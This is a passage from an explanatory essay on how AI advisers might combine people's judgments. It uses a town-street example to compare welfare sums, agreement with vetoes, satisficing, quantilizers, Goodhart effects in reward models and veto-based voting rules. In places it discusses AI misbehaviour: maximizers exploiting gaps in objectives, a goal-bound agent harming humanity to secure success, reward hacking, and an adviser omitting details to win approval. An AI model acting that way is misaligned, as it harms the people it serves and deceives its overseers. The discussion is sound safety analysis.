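Each person's weight is the same for every option. Harsanyi argued separately that everyone should have equal weight, because someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group would want to maximize average welfare.

An adviser that follows Harsanyi's theorem will never recommend plan 2, the shared street, while plans 1 and 3 are available, because no set of weights puts it first. An even draw between plans 1 and 3 Pareto-dominates plan 2, as the table of lotteries showed, so the draw's weighted sum is at least as high. The draw's score is the average of the scores of plans 1 and 3, so at least one of those plans scores at least as high as the draw. If only the commuters have any weight, the draw ties with plan 2, but plan 3 beats both.

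The product ranks plan 2 first, but it breaks one of Harsanyi's conditions, unanimity over gambles. A draw with a 51% chance of the wider road and a 49% chance of the pedestrian street is worth 64.5, 64.7 and 55.7 to the three groups, so all of them prefer it to plan 2. An adviser that maximizes the expected product would still choose plan 2. Defenders of the product can answer that the draw is certain to leave one group below its bar, and they may reasonably want the adviser to take that into account. But they then have to give up unanimity over gambles, which seems hard to object to on its own.

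### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. In Critch's example of what can go wrong otherwise, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

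A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum ignores the color, except perhaps to break ties. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half and each owner gets 20. Below 1/3 it gives Bob everything, and above 2/3 it gives Alice everything. A different robot could give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each owner expects to win with 90% probability, so each values this policy at 27. Both prefer it to an even split, but no fixed weights can produce it.

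Critch proves that any Pareto-optimal policy must have two features. It has to estimate each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and it has to shift weight over time toward whoever better predicted what the machine observes. After an observation o, Alice's weight becomes proportional to

w(Alice) × P(o according to Alice)

and Bob's changes in the same way. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice now has 90% of the weight, which is above the 2/3 at which she gets the whole cake. When two people share the same beliefs, their weights never move and Harsanyi's formula returns.

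In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet. Similarly, residents of the town who expect a trial closure to reduce traffic and commuters who expect gridlock might both accept a rule that closes the street if the trial goes well and widens the road if it doesn't.

It is less clear that such a bet is good for them. "Pareto optimal" here means that, given what each believes beforehand, no other policy looks at least as good to both and better to one. Whatever color the cake turns out to be, the bet yields 30 points in total and the even split yields 40. If red and green are equally likely, Alice and Bob each average 15 points from the bet, which both preferred to a guaranteed 20. Critch assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from the disagreement, but that doesn't make both of them right. The example counts against using fixed weights to predict what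 people will agree to. It also shows that people can all accept a plan because at least one of them is mistaken.

Critch doesn't treat Pareto optimality as enough for a deal. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal, but Bob would refuse to help pay for it. Any agreement has to give each party at least what they could get without one, so the acceptance bars still apply.

### The case for agreement

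One practical argument for agreement is that a welfare function is no use if the shared system it was meant for is never built. Critch writes that if the parties can't agree on what such a system should do, they may build separate systems that compete with each other, and that between states this could become an arms race.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose research on AI that finds plans several parties can carry out together while still disagreeing about facts and values. They compare this task to that of a chief executive whose directors are deadlocked over the company's priorities. A plan that partly addresses each director's concerns can keep the company running without settling the argument.

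Critch and Krueger expect shared control to make AI development safer as well. Two groups may each be willing to expose the public to some danger to pursue their own goals. Since an accident would hurt both, a body that includes both should give public safety more attention than either group would alone. They also warn that methods for finding plans people will agree to could help someone manipulate those people, and that people who can get things done without settling their factual disagreements might lose the habit of finding out who is right. Alice and Bob's bet is a small example, since they might not have made it if they had compared notes about the robot's sensors.

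Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add a political argument. Even if a single AI system could serve everyone's combined preferences impartially, they say, no developer able to build it would have an incentive to do so. The more likely result is a system that serves its creators' values and holds enormous power. Negotiated standards require less goodwill, because self-interested parties can agree to rules that benefit them all. The parties can also settle what a self-driving car or an AI assistant must and must not do without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome.

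Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also defend some vetoes on moral grounds. They suggest that copyright holders might have the right to refuse a language model that could reproduce their stories, even if most users said they would enjoy it and adding up those answers favored building it. Copyright holders might have this right either because mutual respect requires taking their claims seriously or because everyone would endorse such a rule once they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

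Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to using bare preferences for either purpose. A record of someone's choices looks the same whether they put career before family out of ambition or under pressure from others. It also leaves out their reasons, so a dispute over free speech and harmful speech looks like a difference in taste. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to work with "thick" models of value, which restrict what can count as a value or a norm. One possible restriction, which they take from contractualism, admits only principles people can defend with reasons nobody could reasonably reject. They concede the approach is still mostly theoretical.

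This argument gives little support to the bars in the street example. A "yes" to the bus lane reveals no more about a person's reasons than a score of 60 does, and it can equally result from habit or pressure. A plan can also pass the contractualist test while someone votes against it.

Reaching agreement also takes time and organization, which some groups have more of than others. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, favors contractualist approaches but warns that their quality may depend on a community's capacity to run the discussions they require. A shopkeepers' association can send someone to every meeting about the street, but commuters from a dozen suburbs probably can't, so a negotiated standard may favor the shopkeepers.

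Sometimes people will not agree at all. For these cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an AI system could follow norms that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party can run its own system. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous where the effects on others are large, though they hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. The town is in this more dangerous position, because the three groups can't each have their own main street.

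### The case for welfare

A veto protects only those who have one. In Chen and Hooker's example of mortgage lending, the people with a stake in the system may include the applicants, the bank, its stockholders and the wider community, but normally the bank alone decides whether to use it. A welfare function can still count the applicants. It can also favor a loan to a disadvantaged applicant with a somewhat higher risk of default, if that applicant would gain more from it. Chen and Hooker think people object to biased lending largely because it harms those who are already badly off, so they would measure that harm directly instead of only comparing approval rates between groups. The designer also has to choose how much weight to give equality, and others can then challenge that choice.

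Requiring everyone's consent can block changes that most people would consider worthwhile. Korinek and Balwit give the example of an AI system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs. They think society should weigh such harms against the benefits rather than aim to eliminate them all, and that it may decide to go ahead. Workers with a veto could stop the system or hold out for most of what it earns.

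Their example of two competing companies shows that the problem is more general. When one company improves its AI system and takes customers from the other, the second company would never have agreed to the change. Society allows this as long as consumers benefit and the companies obey the law. A market could not work if everyone who stood to lose customers had a veto. Supporters of agreement as the target therefore need some way to decide whose objections count, beyond the fact that someone objects.

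Even so, Korinek and Balwit use welfare functions only as a theoretical benchmark, and rely in practice on their partial ordering. They point out that someone who tries to serve society's preferences but gets them wrong, or fails to notice when they change, is acting as a dictator. They also see rights as protecting certain interests while leaving other choices open. A right resembles an acceptance bar that covers only some kinds of loss. Commuters might have a right to safe crossings, for example, but not to their current travel times.

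### Unfair starting points

If each group's bar equals the value of leaving things as they are, the group that does best today has the highest bar. Suppose the current street were worth 35 to the residents, 35 to the shopkeepers and 80 to the commuters. The total would still be 150, and the four plans would have the same values as before. Only plan 3 would then be acceptable, because the commuters would reject anything worth less than 80. The commuters, already far ahead, would get a wider road, and the residents and shopkeepers would accept it because it is slightly better for them than the current street.

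Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize the problem, and one answer they mention is to require that everyone benefit compared with a fair starting position, which need not be the present one. The town might set every bar at 50 regardless of who benefits from the current street. Plans 2 and 4 would then be acceptable again, but the commuters would have to accept a fall from 80 to 55. To explain to them why 50 is fair, the town would have to compare their interests with everyone else's. Requiring unanimity seemed to avoid such comparisons only because it took the starting point for granted.

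The default also matters when people oversee a system that is already running. Critch and Krueger ask who should be able to shut down an AI system controlled by several parties. If a shutdown requires everyone's consent, any one party can keep the system running. If each party can order a shutdown alone, they may stop the system so often that it becomes useless. A veto always favors whatever happens without agreement, so someone has to choose that default with care.

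### People who cannot refuse

The families on the road parallel to the main street have no vote. Suppose plan 1, the pedestrian street, would send traffic past their doors, so that it is worth 10 to them and each of the other plans is worth 50. If the town pays the commuters compensation worth 30 points, the three groups with votes will all accept plan 1, and the families will be worse off. If the town includes the families in the sum, plan 1 scores 200 and the wider road scores 230, the highest of the four. A welfare function can include people who can't vote if whoever writes it remembers them.

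Future people are in a similar position, like those who will one day live beside the shared nuclear waste repository that Taebi discussed.

 

Supporters of agreement can appoint someone to speak for these people, or ask what they would agree to if they could. Either way, someone has to estimate how the plan would affect people who can't correct the estimate, which is also what a welfare function requires. Agreement then loses much of its advantage, which comes from people judging their own interests.

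### Contested comparisons

The main objection to welfare functions is that they compare one person's gains with another's. A much smaller change than the doubled scale in the first section would alter the ranking here. If each of the commuters' points counted as 1.15, the wider road would beat the pedestrian street by 193.5 to 193. So a modest disagreement about how much the commuters' interests matter would decide whether the town closes the street to cars or widens it for them.

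Some comparisons are much easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are generally skeptical of adding up preferences, give the example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient and someone else who would become severely ill without that protection. The second person's interest is clearly greater, even without an exact scale. They insist only that such a judgment needs a moral justification, which utility theory can't supply.

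Supporters of welfare can also reply that agreement only postpones comparisons. After agreeing to plan 1 with payments, the groups still have to divide 40 points of gain, and every division that leaves each group at or above its bar is acceptable. Choosing among these divisions is a bargaining problem, which the section on combining judgments covers.

### Hostile preferences

Both targets can go wrong when people want others to do badly. Suppose the shopkeepers resented the residents, so that they subtracted two points from a plan's value for every point the residents gained over the current street, and added two for every point the residents lost. Plan 2 would then be worth 40 to them instead of 60, so they would reject it, and new paving would be the only acceptable plan. The wider road would have the highest sum, 200 points, partly because the shopkeepers would enjoy the residents' losses.

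Payments can sometimes overcome this kind of hostility. If the residents gave the shopkeepers 3⅓ points, the shopkeepers would accept plan 2, in part because the payment hurts the residents. But this rewards the shopkeepers for their resentment, and stronger hostility may make a deal impossible. One decision-maker might prefer no plan to any plan that fails to punish a certain opponent, while the opponent rejects every plan that does. One such pair is enough to leave a whole group without an acceptable plan, and larger groups are more likely to contain one.

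A welfare function could leave these feelings out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including the welfare of others. Counting only the first kind would restore the shopkeepers' original numbers, but it would also discard the altruism and dislike of inequality that Shirali and colleagues want to include. Their formula can't separate fairness from envy, because a person with a high α gains whenever someone better off loses, whatever the motive.

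Contractualists would ask the shopkeepers why they object. If their reason is that the residents would benefit, the residents don't have to respect it, so it would not justify a veto. This seems the better answer, but it gives someone the power to decide which reasons count, and an AI adviser with that power would do much more than record who accepted.

### When a veto is worth its price

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the procedure a system uses to make decisions from the standard that makes a decision right. A council that cares only about welfare might still give each group a veto, because the groups know more about their own losses than the council does. Which target should give way then depends partly on how much welfare is lost to the veto and how far anyone can trust the welfare estimates.

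The commuters' veto lowers the town's welfare by 15 points out of 190, and weighting their interests slightly differently would change which plan maximizes welfare. That is a weak reason to overrule a group that says it would be much worse off. If the town can reliably pay the commuters, it should offer plan 1 with the payment. Otherwise, plan 2 is the sensible choice.

The argument for the veto is much weaker in the version of the street example where the commuters start at 80. Their bar protects an advantage that the other groups have good reason to question, and respecting it leaves the wider road as the only option. The town could reasonably overrule the commuters and build the shared street, perhaps compensating them while they adjust. It would owe them an explanation of why having an advantage now doesn't entitle them to keep it.

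## Settling for good enough instead of the maximum

The street example has so far treated its welfare numbers as correct. A real adviser would work from estimates, and choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favor options whose welfare is greatly overestimated. Asking only for a good-enough option might avoid this. How well it works depends on how the adviser chooses among the good-enough options and how large the errors can get.

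### Heitzig's case against maximizing

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that powerful AI agents should not maximize anything. He reasons that a powerful agent can produce a world with very low welfare unless its objective matches welfare almost perfectly. Nobody can write such an objective, because theorists have tried for centuries to define welfare and still disagree. It is also unclear whether anyone can keep AI systems from becoming powerful. Heitzig therefore favors building agents that don't optimize, which he considers necessary but not sufficient for safety.

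The argument depends on how much damage a slightly wrong objective can do. In the street example the damage is limited, because the adviser can only choose among four plans and none of them is a catastrophe. An agent that invents its own plans could do more damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the harm from giving an AI system an incomplete statement of its user's goals when resources are limited. Heitzig uses their model to argue that a maximizer exploits whatever the objective leaves out, while an agent that aims for a moderate score exploits it much less. If the town's score omitted street trees, a maximizer would fell every tree whose removal raised the score even slightly, while an adviser that had already reached its target would have no reason to fell them.

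### Aiming for a range

In Heitzig's alternative, the user gives the agent an aspiration, which is a range for the expected return (the total of some measured quantity, averaged over the possible outcomes). The agent then looks for a way of acting whose expected return falls anywhere in that range. Heitzig gives the example of booking a flight. The cheapest flight might be in a single-propeller plane without seat belts that the passenger has to fly themselves. A better request sets a maximum price, a maximum duration and the safety equipment required.

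*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once. The acceptability target is one kind of aspiration, because if the town requires an expected value of at least 50 for each group, that aspiration permits exactly the lotteries that everyone in the street example would accept.

At each step, their algorithm picks one candidate action freely. If that action would miss the range, the algorithm mixes in others that miss it in a different direction, while keeping the first action as likely as possible. It then works out a new range for the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the original range if that range is achievable and the agent's model of its environment is correct.

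Suppose the town asks for an expected sum between 172 and 178. The shared street, at 175, meets this by itself. But if the free choice is new paving, at 152, the algorithm might balance it with the pedestrian street, at 190. A 47% chance of paving and a 53% chance of the pedestrian street bring the expected sum to 172. Both results are outside the range, and the commuters would reject one of them.

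Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that keep the variation low or avoid side effects. They advise against strictly minimizing variation or side effects, because they want to avoid the unintended consequences of optimization. Instead, the agent should choose at random, with better actions more likely to be chosen. They regard random choice among adequate actions as a precaution in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

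An agent with a modest goal may still go to extremes to make sure it succeeds. In the discussion of Heitzig's agenda, a commenter named Seth pointed out that an AI system told to make a billion paperclips might eliminate humanity to improve its odds. Heitzig's answer is to specify a chance of success well below 100%, so that reaching the goal does not become a maximization problem "through the backdoor". The town might ask for a 90% chance that all three groups accept. But a request for *at least* 90% would still permit the agent to pursue certainty, which only an upper limit on the chance of success would rule out.

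### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers, which limit extreme actions by staying close to ordinary behavior. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, such as the best 10%.

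Since that share has probability q under the base distribution, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

The guarantee covers harms the designer didn't foresee. Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that human planners propose would cause a disaster that the utility function doesn't account for. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% of plans then causes a disaster at most once in 1,000 choices, and one that uses the top 1% at most once in 100. A maximizer picks the disastrous plan every time if that plan scores highest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to drawing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. According to *When to use quantilization*, no other method achieves more utility under the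 same limit on how much more likely any action may become.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If planners often propose harmful plans, a limit of ten times their error rate gives no real protection. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Small risks also accumulate, since a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 independent decisions. A quantilizer will also never propose an excellent street design that no planner would have thought of.

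### Does every agent maximize something?

Another commenter objected that the idea of an agent that doesn't optimize is incoherent. If an agent never makes a circle of trades that leaves it with less than it started with, the argument goes, then some utility function describes its preferences. The agent therefore seems to maximize that function, whatever its designers intended.

Heitzig agrees that such a function always exists but thinks this is trivial. Take any program P that turns an input x into an output P(x), and define

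f(x, y) = 1 if y = P(x), and 0 otherwise

The program always returns the y with the highest value of f, but f was constructed afterward from what the program already did. A maximizer instead starts with a function and searches for whatever scores highest on it. Heitzig concludes that a program can be equivalent to a maximizer without being one.

This reply seems right, because the danger comes from the search. A thermostat that turns on the heating at 18 degrees also "maximizes" a function of this kind, but nobody expects it to do anything extreme. However, the reply doesn't show that an agent built without maximization will stay that way. MIRI notes that an agent looking for a good-enough result might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get the result. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if handing over its decisions would be unusual under the base distribution.

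### Wrong goals without maximization

Seth mainly objected that maximization is a distraction, because any highly competent agent whose goals differ from ours is dangerous. A world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things people don't care about is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. He argued that power and resources help with almost any goal, including a limited one.

Heitzig replied that people might survive if an agent turned a tenth of the world into paperclips, but not if it turned everything into paperclips. He agreed that power is useful for limited goals too, but had not seen a formal argument that agents without a maximization goal would seek it just as often. Seth conceded that such agents probably improve the odds, but he didn't want to rely on odds. Their views were close by the end. Removing maximization makes some disasters less likely, but it doesn't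 correct a bad goal, so a town that sets its adviser the wrong target can still get a bad street.

Heitzig's agenda also calls for preventing any agent, human or artificial, from gaining too much power. In later work, he makes people's power the objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose AI agents that "softly" maximize a measure of people's ability to pursue many different goals, and cautiously judge this safer than maximizing utility directly. Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop the measure further in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Even soft maximization departs from the agenda's first rule, which forbids trying to optimize for any metric.

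### Three instructions for an adviser

The town could tell its adviser to propose any plan the three groups will accept. It could instead tell the adviser to maximize the chance that they accept, or to maximize the rating they give. All three instructions sound respectful of people's judgment, but only the first lets the adviser stop once it finds a plan that is good enough.

Suppose the adviser estimates a 99% chance that everyone accepts new paving and a 95% chance for the shared street. If the town asks for any plan with at least a 90% chance, both qualify, and the adviser can recommend the shared street because it is better for every group. An adviser that maximizes the chance of acceptance has to recommend the paving. It also has an incentive to raise that chance from 99% to 99.9%, perhaps by leaving out a detail that someone might object to.

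Maximizing the rating pushes a system further than seeking agreement does, because a rating can keep rising after everyone has agreed. RLHF trains models this way, and the section on sycophancy covers the problems with using approval as the score.

An adviser asked for any acceptable plan could propose any plan that qualifies, as the search through the town's plans showed. *Defining a limited satisficer* warns that an agent aiming for good enough can still behave in many pathological ways. A commenter on the post observed that an agent satisfied with ten paperclips might make ten paperclips and kill everyone, if it found that plan first. Another suggested examining options in rough order of effort and side effects, from least to most, so that an agent asked to adjust the light in a room would try the curtains long before it considered blocking the sun.

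In *A Praxeology for Rational Negotiation*, Stirling and Moon object to Simon's satisficing because it is hard to set a sensible bar without first finding out what the best option would achieve. Acceptance bars partly avoid this problem, since each group sets its own by looking at the current street.

### What a noisy score does to the choice

A numerical example shows how much value is lost by settling for good enough. Suppose an adviser has 1,000 options, and each option's score is its true value plus an error. True values and errors are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the two vary equally, an option's true value is on average half its score.

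The highest of the 1,000 scores averages about 4.6, so the option that earns it has an expected true value of about 2.3. About 79 options score above 2, with an average score of 2.6, so a random pick among them has an expected true value of about 1.3. Settling for a random pick gives up about one point of expected true value, so the top-scoring option is the better choice even though about half of its score is luck.

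This supports a criticism in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper argues that optimizing less strongly would make agents perform significantly worse, because the restriction applies to everything they do, not only to harmful shortcuts. It argues that the safety gained probably wouldn't justify the lost performance.

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so. The last column of the table uses errors from the Cauchy distribution. Half of these errors lie between −1 and 1, but about three in every 1,000 exceed 100.

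| How the adviser chooses | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all options | 0 | 0 |
| At random from scores above 2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| At random from the top 1% of scores | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Top score | 2.3 | 0.01 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the top score is usually above 100. No true value is close to that, so the score is almost all error and barely reflects the option's merit. Picking at random among the options that score above 2 now does far better than picking the one with the top score.

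Randomness alone doesn't help if the bar is too high. Picking at random from the top 1%, as a strict quantilizer would, is barely better than ignoring the scores, and raising the bar from 2 to 10 cuts the expected true value from 0.5 to 0.1. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value of the options above the bar falls back to the average for all options as the bar rises. They note that this could describe a satisficing agent that picks acceptable actions at random. They also show that RLHF's penalty for departing from the model's earlier behavior may not help, because with heavy-tailed errors a model can get an enormous reward while barely changing its behavior and becoming no more useful.

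### When selection does harm

In the table, choosing the top score under heavy-tailed errors is useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that it can also be harmful. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They find only a very weak version of the law for normal errors, but a strong one when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, so that higher scores among the top options go with lower true values. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that if scores and true values have a correlation of 0.9, the adviser should be no more selective than taking the top 49%. Safely choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

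Things can get worse when errors depend on true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct a case in which large errors mostly accompany low true values, so that pushing the score up drives the true value toward its minimum. Even normal errors can cause trouble if they vary more for bad options than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have a wider spread, more samples help at first and then hurt. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

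N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by one point and the standard deviations by half a point, this is about 7 samples. If the standard deviations differ by only a quarter of a point, it is about 3,000.

Real reward models have mostly looked better than the worst cases. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found scores consistent with light tails, though they expect the errors to depend on true value. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. In one, the share of correct programs peaked when the reward model chose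 between two samples, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three others, choosing by score was worse than choosing at random even with two samples.

Both groups tested a Starling reward model with 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues thought its scores were probably light-tailed, yet it was among the models that made code worse in the tests by Gui and colleagues. So the overall spread of scores is a poor warning of this problem. A developer has to check whether the top-scoring answers are correct, and Gui and colleagues used such checks to decide how many samples to allow. In the six problem cases, this raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average compared with always taking the best of 32. In the other cases they kept all 32 samples, so they didn't limit the search where there was no need. A town can't check its adviser this way, because nobody knows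 the true value of a street plan before it is built. The town therefore has more reason to stop at a plan that is clearly good enough, especially when the top-scoring plan is unlike anything planners have tried.

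## Combining the judgments of several decision-makers

An adviser that knows how each group judges every plan still has to turn those judgments into one recommendation. Social choice theory, which studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, offers many rules for this, and they don't all select the same plan for the street.

The residents and shopkeepers rank the plans in the same order: the pedestrian street (plan 1), the shared street (plan 2), new paving (plan 4) and the wider road (plan 3). The commuters prefer the wider road, then the shared street, new paving and the pedestrian street. Suppose each group has one vote.

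### Counting votes

Majority comparison puts every pair of plans to a separate vote. Plan 1 beats each of the other three by two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The result would be the same if the commuters lost 300 points instead of 30, because only the order of each voter's preferences counts.

The Borda rule gives a plan 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second place and 1 for each third. Plans 1 and 2 tie at 6 points, and the other two plans get 3 each. The shared street gets 6 points because it is everyone's second choice.

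In approval voting, people vote for as many options as they like, and the option with the most votes wins. If each group approves every plan that meets its acceptance bar, plans 2 and 4 tie with three votes each, while plans 1 and 3 get two. Approval voting finds an acceptable plan whenever the list contains one, but it can't break this tie.

### Nash bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that uses the bars and also counts how far each group rises above its own. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) describes the aim as giving every party at least its outside option while maximizing the product of their gains. In the notation of the earlier sections, the rule picks the option x that maximizes

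(u₁(x) − τ₁) × (u₂(x) − τ₂) × (u₃(x) − τ₃)

among the options that meet every bar. Plan 2 scores 10 × 10 × 5 = 500. Plan 4 scores 0 × 2 × 0 = 0, so the rule separates the two plans that tied under approval voting.

Bargaining theory usually assumes that the parties can agree on lotteries over the options. If the town allows lotteries, the Nash solution gives plan 1 a 42% chance and plan 3 a 58% chance, which is worth about 61, 63 and 60 points to the three groups. If the town instead allows lossless payments, plan 1 leaves 40 points to divide after every group has reached its bar. The Nash solution splits these points equally, because an equal split makes the product of the gains largest. Each group would end up with 63.3 points, including a payment of 43.3 to the commuters.

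### Which rules compare people

The first section showed that changing the scale of the commuters' numbers can change which plan has the highest sum, so choosing by the sum depends on comparing utility between people. Choosing by the highest minimum does too. If the town halves the commuters' numbers, the four plans are worth 10, 27.5, 45 and 25 to them, and the highest-minimum rule switches from plan 2 to the wider road, where the lowest value is the residents' 40. Nash bargaining still picks plan 2, because halving one group's gains halves every plan's product.

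| Rule | Choice among the four plans | Compares utility between people? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | Plan 1 | No |
| Borda | Plans 1 and 2 tie | No |
| Approval voting | Plans 2 and 4 tie | No |
| Nash bargaining | Plan 2 | No |
| Proportional veto core | Plan 2 | No |
| Highest minimum | Plan 2 | Yes |
| Highest sum | Plan 1 | Yes |

A rule with a "no" in the last column is not necessarily neutral. Giving each group one vote is a judgment about how much each group matters. If the town instead gave each person a vote and most of the voters were commuters, majority comparison would pick the wider road.

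### The proportional veto core

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving each group of voters the power to block a share of the options that grows with the group's size. With n voters and m options, a group of x voters can veto

f(x) = ⌈xm/n⌉ − 1

options, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The group blocks an option if all its members prefer at least m − f(x) other options to it. The options that no group blocks form the proportional veto core.

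With three voters and four plans, one voter can veto one plan, two can veto two, and all three together can veto three. The commuters rank plan 1 last, so they can block it alone. The residents can block plan 3 for the same reason. The residents and shopkeepers together can block plan 4, the new paving, because they both prefer plans 1 and 2 to it. Nobody can block plan 2, the shared street. The residents and shopkeepers would need two plans that they both prefer to it, and they have only one. The core therefore contains only plan 2.

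The groups can reach the same result by taking turns striking out the remaining plan they like least. Whatever order they go in, the three strikes remove plans 1, 3 and 4.

### Common ground among unlimited statements

Moulin's definition needs a finite list, but a language model can write any number of plans or statements. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) adapts the core to this case. Its main example is the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements and picks one using the Schulze voting rule.

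Chooi and colleagues argue that Schulze is the wrong rule for finding common ground because it is majoritarian. It always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and compares chains of majority wins when majorities form a cycle. In the street example, it would pick plan 1 over the commuters' objection. The Habermas Machine's developers found that minorities did influence the winning statements, but Chooi and colleagues point out that this was an average across experiments, and they want a guarantee for every group discussion.

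They replace the list of options with a probability distribution, such as the statements a language model would write in response to a given prompt. A coalition containing a share t of the voters blocks a statement if its members all prefer a set of statements whose probability is greater than

1 − t + ε

With ε = 0, a coalition of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the model's possible statements to it. Raising ε makes blocking harder. The critical ε of a statement is the smallest value at which no coalition can block it, so lower is better. If the four street plans are equally likely, the critical ε is 0 for plan 2 and about 0.08 for plan 1.

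Some allowance is necessary because the core can be empty when there are infinitely many options. If all the voters prefer each statement in an endless series to the one before, together they can block any of them. Chooi and colleagues prove that for any positive ε, the unblocked statements have a total probability of at least ε.

Their algorithm extends the procedure of taking turns:

1. Draw a number of statements at random from the distribution.
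2. Pick a random voter and remove the statement that this voter likes least among those remaining.
3. Repeat step 2 until one statement is left.

To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the algorithm needs on the order of log(1/(εδ))/ε² statements and about as many answers, regardless of population size. No method can do much better in the worst case, because Chooi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² for both.

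For ε = 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, 30 random statements are enough to include one that nobody can block, but identifying it with the same confidence takes about 10,800 statements by the formula in the proof. Nobody can pick their least favorite from 10,800 statements, and replacing each such question with comparisons of two statements would take about 58 million comparisons. The guarantee therefore matters mainly as evidence that the method doesn't break down as populations grow.

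Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. For each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 mini write one statement for each of 100 invented personas, then rank all 100 statements as each persona would. The voting rules used only 20 of the personas and 20 of the statements. The table gives the average critical ε of the winners, measured against the full set. "Veto by consumption" is a version of the veto procedure in which everyone strikes at the same time.

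| Rule | Abortion | Range over the six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0 to 0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 to 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 to 0.0108 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 | 0.0128 to 0.0865 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072 to 0.0609 |

Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. Schulze did worse than the veto rule, but its average was never much above 0.01. These results are weak evidence against Schulze in ordinary use, so the case against it depends on the occasional group where a majority overrides a minority's strong objection. The same model wrote and ranked all the statements, and real people may disagree more sharply. On data from real elections, where each rule used every vote, Borda again did best among the standard rules and plurality did worst.

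Chooi and colleagues also had the model write a new compromise statement. This worked well for the mixed population, but less well when all the voters were conservatives. On abortion, a statement written with no information about the voters had an average critical ε of 0.28, worse than a random pick from the existing statements. Giving the model descriptions of 20 of the voters lowered this to 0.11. The average for the veto rule stayed at 0.001.

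### Who writes the list

The veto core's protection for minorities depends on which options are on the list, which Chooi and colleagues treat as a strength. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and voters regard the neutral ones as interchangeable. Duplicates don't affect the result under the Schulze method, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it to the neutral text. Under the veto core, any minority of more than 1% can block the insult because its members prefer the other 99 statements.

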